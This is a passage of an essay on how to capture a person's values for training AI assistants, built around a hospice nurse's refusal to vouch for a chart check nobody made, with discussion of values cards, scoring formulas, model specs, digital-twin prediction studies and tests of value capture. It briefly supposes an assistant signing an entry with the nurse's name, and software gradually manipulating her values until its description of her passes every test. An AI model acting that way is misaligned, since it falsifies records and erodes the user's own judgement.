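- gaps between the chart and what somebody actually did
- people who will rely on an entry and can't check it
- the flush of discomfort when I'm about to vouch for something I didn't see
- ways to help a colleague that leave the record true

To train an assistant, a developer needs a criterion that a rater can apply to its answers, such as "The answer does not propose an entry for a check that nobody made."

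| Step | What remains | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Her account of the moment, in order | Whatever she couldn't recall or put into words |
| Values card | Four things she attends to | The order of events, her fondness for this colleague, and her certainty that she must refuse |
| Rule for judging answers | No entries for checks that nobody made | Her discomfort, which a model can't consult, the search for another way to help, and her name |
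| Score | One number per answer | Which rule the answer broke |

The loss of her name matters in practice. Suppose the assistant finds that another nurse made the two o'clock check, adds it to the chart, and signs it with our nurse's name because she is on shift. This satisfies the rule, since somebody made the check, but she would object as soon as she saw her signature. The developer can add a rule about signatures, but would have to go back to the transcript or ask her to find out that it was needed.

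The last step, turning rules into a score, has a real counterpart in a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four chatbot answers to a sensitive question, then rate criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset held about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions.

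In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

to the answer's score, which the researchers then divide by the highest score any answer could get. Suppose the nurse writes in her rule about checks that nobody made and gives it a 10. Only she will have rated it, because participants didn't see one another's additions, so it is worth 10 × 1 = 10. If 16 people gave "offers complete, practical help" an average of 6, that criterion is worth 6 × 2 = 12. An answer that helpfully fills in the chart scores 12/22, or about 0.55, and one that declines without offering much help scores 10/22, or about 0.45.

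Hitzig and colleagues don't claim this is the best formula, and they published the separate criteria so that others could try alternatives. They also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each question, which they say favours the dominant views among participants. During cleaning, language models removed criteria that were too unclear to apply, including some that were "excessively subjective". That makes sense for a scoring tool, but it might remove criteria such as "I'd need to be able to put my name to it".

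In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering of two answers about three times in four. The criteria therefore carry information about what people prefer, but they may not always be the reasons for those preferences. Participants ranked the answers before they rated the criteria, and people readily find good reasons for choices they have already made. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare versions of GPT-5, and training a model on them would be a further step.

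### The case for more structure

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an alignment target should not be built from either preferences or plain text. They propose *thick models of value*, which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values anyone should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words without determining what people talk about.

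Some of their objections to preferences are familiar from Zhi-Xuan's earlier work, such as that preferences don't record people's reasons. A newer objection is that the usual ways of correcting preferences rely on an unstated view of what is good for people. Economists who set aside choices made under addiction, or who ask what someone would want with full information, must decide which conditions distort a choice and how much information is enough, and preferences can't settle that. Edelman and colleagues add that nobody can choose useful questions without such a view. To find out whether someone has integrity, an interviewer has to ask about keeping promises under pressure or choosing between truth and kindness, and anyone who knows to ask about those already has an idea of what integrity is.

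They also think preferences misdescribe social acts. People bow because bowing is how one shows respect in their community, but ranking bowing above not bowing makes it look as if they like bending forward. Similarly, a nurse can vouch for a chart entry by signing it only because she shares that practice with inspectors and families.

Plain text can include all of this, but they object that it is ambiguous. Suppose developers instruct an assistant to "be helpful to users", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the ideas, and "helpful" doesn't determine which. If it chooses badly, developers can't easily tell which word it misread, and a correction such as "but be safe" may cause new problems elsewhere. Text can also include things that aren't values, such as political slogans and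 suggestions from the model that a tired user merely agreed to.

Edelman and colleagues group the remedies under four headings. A developer can restrict what a value may be about, as values cards do; require a link to an actual practice or a hard choice somebody faced; test whether a supposed value holds up from several points of view; or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one.

The argument against text is weaker than it looks, because a values card is also text. A model has to interpret "people who will rely on an entry" just as it has to interpret "helpful", and may do so inconsistently. Nobody has shown that a capable model applies the nurse's card more reliably than her transcript. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". A better argument for cards is that people can inspect them. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a model told simply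 to be wise might fill in the details well, but nobody would know which values it was using. If the assistant cites a line of the nurse's card, she can at least see whether it has misunderstood the line.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would put some of the structure into a model of how people decide. The model has three stages: *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. At the blank box, the nurse evaluates each option by several standards: whether it is honest, helps her colleague, and gets the ward through the inspection. She then commensurates these judgements, which means combining them into an overall ranking as far as she can, and finally she acts. Here honesty settles the matter. If a patient asks whether he will die tonight and his daughter has begged her not to tell him, she may be unable to rank the options, and the model can leave them unranked.

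People needn't go through the stages for every decision. They can store the result of earlier thinking and act from habit, which would explain why the nurse feels nothing at the fortieth blank box. Interviews could inform the first two stages by showing what she checks before she calls an entry a lie and which trade-offs she refuses to make. The model has no separate place for feeling. A phenomenologist could say that she becomes aware of the evaluation through feeling, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could agree without changing the model. They propose the three stages as a productive way to model decisions, and leave open how a system would learn a particular person's standards.

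### What companies write down

In practice, the largest AI companies describe the values they want in prose. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

Anthropic's early constitution for Claude was a list of short principles. A language model used them to judge pairs of answers, and those judgements served as training data. In a talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord gave one principle as an example of vagueness. Under it, the model had to choose the answer that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that includes reasons and relies more on Claude's judgement than on fixed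 rules. This partly answers the complaint that text leaves out why a value matters. But the reasons are Anthropic's, and no paragraph is based on an interview with a user.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The Model Spec treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that person values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

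Treating instructions this way is sensible for most requests, and it respects people's right to decide for themselves. OpenAI defended a similar approach in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. But the nurse's case is awkward for this approach. At the end of a twelve-hour shift she types "finish the chart for me", which, taken literally, includes filling in the blank box. An assistant that remembers what she once told it about that box has a reason to leave it blank and tell her it has done so. The rule about honesty might lead it to do the same without knowing anything about her.

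Guidance would help with hard cases, such as how a model should weigh a present instruction against a remembered value. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI collected views from over 1,000 people and turned them into proposed changes to the document. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as unfeasible or contrary to its principles. Participants therefore have some say in the text, but the text describes how a model should treat everyone, and the model can get the nurse's own reasons only from what she tells it.

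### Whether the dispute is only about detail

Every format described so far turns the nurse's experience into a record that someone else can read. One might conclude that this defeats the phenomenologists' argument. They complained that choices leave out what matters, but the transcript they now offer is also a record made from outside. On this view, the two sides disagree only about how detailed the record should be.

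That is largely right about the data claim. The claim requires evidence about experience, and nobody can train a model on evidence that isn't written down or measured. A critic who says every record fails equally has to explain why the problem with the signature was visible in the transcript but not in the list of her past choices.

The transcript and the card are detailed in different ways. The transcript preserves the order of events and the signature, while the card is easier to compare with other people's and harder to fill with slogans. A developer who keeps only the cards because they are tidier may lose an important detail that appears only in the transcript.

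A thousand scores from a rater who has read the transcript closely can teach a model a good deal, because the pattern of high and low scores reflects what the rater understood. This is true even though a single score contains almost nothing of the transcript. What the raters had read would then matter more than the format they answered in. Alternatively, the hospice could leave her account out of training and let the assistant read it while working. This avoids scoring, but the result then depends on how well the model interprets her words. She could also read the assistant's summary of her account and correct it, which she can't do with a reward model.

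### Using the body's signals as a reward

Some researchers have used signals from the body instead of words. In 2017 Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues taught a robot with signals from an EEG cap, which records electrical activity at the scalp. A person made a gesture and watched what the robot did. People's brains produce a characteristic response when they notice an error, and the robot used this response to learn which action each gesture called for. In 2019 Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor measured the pulse of people driving in a simulator and trained a network to predict their bodies' reactions from the view of the road. They added these predictions to the reward used to train a simulated car, which then learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

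These signals don't depend on what a person can put into words, and they are hard to embellish. But they are still measured from outside, and somebody has to decide what they mean. A program that recognises the brain's response to an error first needs examples where researchers already know an error occurred. The task in each experiment also set what counted as a good outcome. A wrong action or a near miss is bad for nearly everyone, so the researchers didn't need to ask what the reaction was about.

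The nurse's pulse might jump both when her colleague asks her to fill in the box and when she runs upstairs to answer a call bell. Her pulse would preserve at most a trace of one of the five features of felt value, how the feeling developed over time. An assistant that learned to keep her pulse steady could do so by filling in the box before she saw it. A much better brain scanner might one day show what she objected to as well as that she was upset, but the developer would then have to write that down as a description, and would probably check it by asking her.

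The hospice would do better to use her pulse to choose which moments to ask her about. If it rises at ten past three while she is standing still with a chart in her hand, an interviewer could ask her the next day what was happening.

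## Testing whether a person's values have been captured

Before relying on whatever it builds from the nurse's transcript, the hospice should check that the result describes her values accurately. It can use four tests, each harder to pass than the one before: whether she recognises herself in the description, whether the description predicts her choices, whether she later stands by what the system did for her, and whether the system acts well in situations unlike any in its data.

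| Test | What passing shows | How a wrong description could pass |
|---|---|---|
| She recognises it | It fits how she sees herself | It is flattering, vague or well argued |
| It predicts new choices | It captures regularities in what she does | It fits most people, or predicts her lapses as well as her values |
| She stands by the outcome later | The result suits her once she has lived with it | She has got used to it, or never learned what happened |
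| It guides action in new kinds of case | It captures what connects her choices | Anyone decent would have done the same |

### Recognising oneself

The study in which an AI system inferred 20 people's values from their conversations tested recognition with the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. According to *AI and My Values*, the participants, whose average age was 23, chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot whose instructions told it to be a curious friend and didn't mention values. Each participant then had a long interview in three stages.

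In the first stage, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. In the second, they read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what the wealthy owe society, and rated how much each answer sounded like them. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers based on their chats averaged 77, answers based on a values questionnaire averaged 73, answers based on random values averaged 51, and answers meant to express the opposite of their views averaged 35. The third stage was the blind comparison in which five participants preferred the chart of their values that the AI had filled in from their chats over the one from their own questionnaire.

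The score of 51 for random values shows that a bland, agreeable answer can sound fairly like almost anyone. A bigger problem is that the AI's explanation may persuade people even when its answer is wrong. On the questionnaire, one participant gave five out of six to the importance of living in a secure and stable country. The AI gave it two, because the subject had never come up. After reading this reasoning he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the argument was fluent. The AI could easily miss the nurse's honesty in the same way, since she has no reason to mention it until somebody asks her for a false entry.

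The hospice could make the test harder by asking her to pick her own description from several, including a colleague's, without showing her any reasons. If she picks correctly, the description at least contains something specific to her.

By the end of the study, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but only seven thought it can have them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* compares understanding values without having them to a thermometer, which shows the temperature without feeling warm. The participants' opinions can't show whether a system without experience really understands values.

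That paper proposes a research programme in which researchers ask people "How did it feel?" as well as measuring how well a system performed. In one of its studies, researchers gradually showed people the hidden notes and goals behind Day's side of their conversations. People reinterpreted what had happened but went on saying things like "Day wanted depth". Another study looked at how software engineers experience working with AI agents. These methods can reveal harms that an accuracy score misses, such as the unease of participants who felt exposed by a correct map of their chats. But people can feel understood when they aren't, so the programme needs another way to test whether a system has understood them.

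### Predicting new answers

Making a description more flattering doesn't make it better at predicting what someone will do. The best-known attempt at prediction is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and did so again two weeks later. A language model tried to predict each person's answers from information about them.

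People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers compared the model's accuracy with participants' own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the original simulations reached about 85% of participants' consistency when the model had the interview, and about 70% when it had only demographic facts such as age and race. The researchers have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added simulations based on people's other survey answers.

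| What the prediction used | Survey answers it got right |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A person's own account therefore adds nine percentage points when the model has just their demographics, but only three and a half when it already has their survey answers. A bullet-point summary of the interview did nearly as well (68.7%), so most of the benefit came from the content rather than the wording. Some correct answers had little to do with values. For example, the model could work out that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

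The interviews didn't improve predictions of how participants divided real money with other people in games. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake. After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

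Simulations of particular people, often called *digital twins*, have done worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and ran 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods. They divided the average error by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from one to get an accuracy score. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations that used only demographics and 0.629 for random answers.

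A system can score high on this measure without telling people apart at all. Suppose five nurses rate the importance of honesty at six out of seven and five rate it at seven. A system that predicts 6.5 for all of them has an accuracy of 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92, but doesn't distinguish the nurses who care more from those who care less. Correlation is a better test because it measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for predictions from demographics alone.

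Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging. Their demographic simulations matched a generic simulation 75% of the time, and the person being simulated only 61% of the time. When the model was given both the interview and the survey answers, its answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. The questions probably matter too, since a social survey covers many of the subjects that came up in the interviews.

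*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports the most relevant test for the hospice. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict. A model given the full interview predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly, compared with 39.2% when it was given no information about the person. Always guessing the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time.

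The researchers had a second AI model examine 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the participant's real answer over the alternatives. The interviews did help a model guess people's personality types, which suggests that they revealed character but not how people settle conflicts between values. An interview like this might show that the nurse is conscientious, but not whether she would tell a dying man the truth after his daughter had begged her not to, since a conscientious nurse might do either.

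With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, though Su and colleagues calculate that an improvement of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. If participants would have answered many of the dilemmas differently two weeks later, no interview could have predicted their answers well. The study also tested only one kind of interview, which covered ten areas of psychology and invited stories but didn't take people back through a particular conflict between values, as an interviewer could with the nurse and the blank box.

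A similar problem arises in predicting how satisfied people are with their lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about people, such as their income, health and sense of freedom, from a survey of 64,000 respondents in 64 countries. The models' predictions of life satisfaction were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. The difference matters because losing a job or getting married changes life satisfaction by about 0.4 points.

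The models made their largest errors with the least satisfied people and understated differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, actual satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly predicted differences of less than half a point. They gave education too much weight and freedom too little, perhaps because people write about education as a mark of success. These were small models by today's standards, and the regression had the advantage of learning from other respondents' scores. But a system that fills gaps with what people usually write will be least reliable about people whose lives don't match it, such as a nurse who rates a night two out of five but wouldn't have wanted to miss it.

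### Standing by the outcome

Software could predict everything the nurse does and still not distinguish her values from her lapses, such as her click on "accept" at the end of a long shift. The hospice can learn more by letting the software act and asking her later whether she stands by the result. Delayed ratings help for the same reason, provided she knows what happened.

But taking an action can cause a person to approve of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. If the software sends the nurse home and she makes a pleasant evening of it, she may conclude that she wanted to go home all along.

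If she agrees, the hospice could test for this. On 20 evenings when the software's prediction of what she wants is uncertain, it could follow its best guess on ten, picked at random, and do the opposite on the other ten. If she later approves of what it did on nine evenings out of ten in both groups, her approval is almost no evidence of whether the guesses were right. If she approves on nine of the evenings when it followed its guess and only three of the others, the software has probably learned something about her.

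### Acting well in new kinds of case

To find out whether the software has captured what connects her choices, the hospice should test it on a kind of situation it has never seen. The hospice could build the description from only her evenings at the bedside and her rota, then see what the software does with a chart. A test on a random sample of held-back evenings would be too easy, because they resemble the ones in the data.

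To pass, the software has to do more than choose the right action, because any assistant with an ordinary rule about honesty would leave the blank box alone. Similarly, in Su and colleagues' study, guessing the most common answer worked as well as using an hour's interview. The useful test cases are ones where decent people disagree. Suppose a patient's estranged brother arrives at midnight and offers to sit with him. Some nurses would gladly go home, some would stay in the corridor in case the visit went badly, and others would want to say goodbye first. If the software predicts which of these the nurse would want more accurately than a guess based on nurses in general, without having seen a similar case, it has learned something about her that a list of her past choices doesn't contain.

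The studies of digital twins compare a simulation's answers with a person's answers, but they never let the simulation act on the person's behalf.

### A comparison that would bear on the dispute

None of these studies directly tests the data claim, because none compares a record of behaviour with the same record plus careful reports of experience. Researchers could make this comparison by recording each participant's choices and interviewing them about particular experiences. The same model would then write two descriptions of each participant, one from the choices alone and one from the choices and the interviews. Both should be the same length, so that the second doesn't have the advantage of being longer.

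The researchers would give both descriptions to the same assistant and present it with new situations. When the two descriptions led to different actions, the participant would see both actions in random order, without labels or explanations, and choose the one she would stand by. Ideally she would judge after seeing how each turned out.

If the interviews made no difference, each version should win about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the researchers need

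n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent judgements. They could ask 194 people for one each. If they asked for ten from each person, and judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, they would need 1.9 times as many, or about 369 judgements from 37 people. Finding the disagreements could take longer than judging them. If the two versions agreed nine times out of ten, the researchers would have to run about 1,940 situations to find 194 that were worth showing to anyone.

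If the version with interviews clearly did better, that would support the data claim, but the improvement might come from ordinary reasons and facts in the interviews. The nurse might mention that the patient's daughter reads the chart, which a colleague could have learned without asking what anything felt like. So the study needs a third description, based only on her choices and her plainly stated reasons. The phenomenologists' argument would gain real support only if the version with reports of experience also did better than this one.

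An even split would be harder to interpret. With 194 judgements, it would make a true preference above about 57% unlikely, but it wouldn't rule out a smaller one. Phenomenologists could also reply that the interviews were poor, or that the model had failed to use them. The researchers could answer part of this by asking someone who knows the participant well to predict her choices before and after reading the interviews. If the predictions improved, the interviews contained useful information that the model had failed to use.

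The version based on choices alone might even do better. People may describe themselves as they would like to be, and a model that relied on those descriptions would then be wrong about what they value. Su and colleagues found a hint of this. When a transcript did contain evidence related to a dilemma, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's answer less often than the most common answer did.

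No result would settle the whole dispute. A defender of preferences can point out that choosing between two actions expresses a preference, so the interviews would only have helped to estimate what the nurse prefers. The comparison also doesn't test the goal claim, because it measures which action she stands by, not which would make her feel better. It does bear on the understanding claim. If a system without feelings used the interviews to choose well in unfamiliar situations, it would be hard to maintain that only a being with experience can judge such situations correctly. One could still maintain that the system doesn't know what the nurse's sense of loss is like.

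### When the system changes the person

A system could pass every test by changing the nurse until its description of her is true, because each test compares the system with the nurse as she is when tested. Suppose the software starts with the mistaken assumption that she doesn't mind who sits with her patients. It books volunteers, praises her for resting and stops mentioning the evenings she missed. A year later she recognises herself in the description. The software predicts her choices, she stands by the evenings it arranged, and when something new comes up she wants what it suggests.

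Kanwal and Tran argue that this problem is built into the idea of satisfying preferences. They distinguish four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments about who one is, and abstract values. All four change over time, and people form them partly through what they do and the tools they use. Even asking about a preference can alter it. They therefore propose that alignment should govern how AI influences what people come to want. On their account, a person's values should develop coherently, rest on accurate beliefs and be ones she endorses on reflection. The system should stay within limits on manipulation and leave her more able to act for herself.

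This describes the problem better than treating her values as fixed, but the conditions are hard to apply. A system that changes what she values can also change what she endorses on reflection. The hospice also cannot forbid all influence, because schools, doctors and friends change what people value, often for the better. The nurse may have learned to value honest charts from a ward sister who insisted on them.

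Sharma and colleagues take a stricter view, that each person must discover her values for herself. An AI that replaces her judgement with its own may therefore disempower her even if it is meant to help. In their example, someone who believes that a forest matters talks to an AI and comes to feel, without noticing the pressure, that economic needs should come first. The judgement is no longer her own, even though she still has her facts right. Such a change is hard to detect from a single conversation, which seldom shows what someone valued beforehand.

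The hospice would need a record from before the nurses used the software. It could interview 40 nurses, give the software to 20 of them at random, and interview all 40 again after six months. Suppose that at the start, 16 nurses in each group would leave an entry blank if they hadn't made the check, and that six months later 15 of the nurses without the software would still do so, but only seven of those with it. The software has probably changed what the nurses do, and the interviews might show whether it has also changed what they think of a false entry.

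That still wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse. The hospice could ask the nurses who had changed their minds what they had learned, and let them work without the software for a month before deciding again. If most went back to leaving boxes blank, convenience had probably led them to relax a standard they still held. If they didn't, they might have good reasons, or they might no longer hold the standard. The nurse could review her interview from before the software and argue with her earlier view, but somebody would still have to decide how much that view should count.

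### Measuring flourishing

One response is to judge the system both by whether it gives people what they now value and by how well their lives go. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes making *flourishing* a technical target for AI. It compares most current alignment research to psychology when it studied only illness, and argues that a system can avoid every listed harm and still do little to help anyone live well.

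They take their working definition from research that looks at several parts of a person's life: her physical and mental health, satisfaction, sense of purpose, character and close relationships. Such a measure could catch some changes that the nurse no longer notices. If the software left her better rested but with less sense of purpose and fewer close relationships, separate scores would show it even if she were content with her rota.

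The nurse loses sleep by sitting up with the dying, but it gives her a sense of purpose. A single total would hide this trade-off, and any total needs weights. A system that gave health enough weight would send her home for her own good. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this danger of paternalism and propose that users choose their own targets, including a system that simply follows instructions. They distinguish guidance that someone has agreed to from goals that experts impose.

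Letting her choose respects her judgement, but if the software has already changed what she values, it may also have changed which target she would pick. A measure of flourishing was supposed to help with that problem. She could choose the weights before she starts using the software, and agree to talk to someone she trusts before any later change. Laukkonen and colleagues leave defining and testing the targets largely to future research, so the hospice would do better to use the scores as a warning than to train the software to raise them. A fall in her sense of purpose after the volunteers arrive would be a good reason to interview her again.
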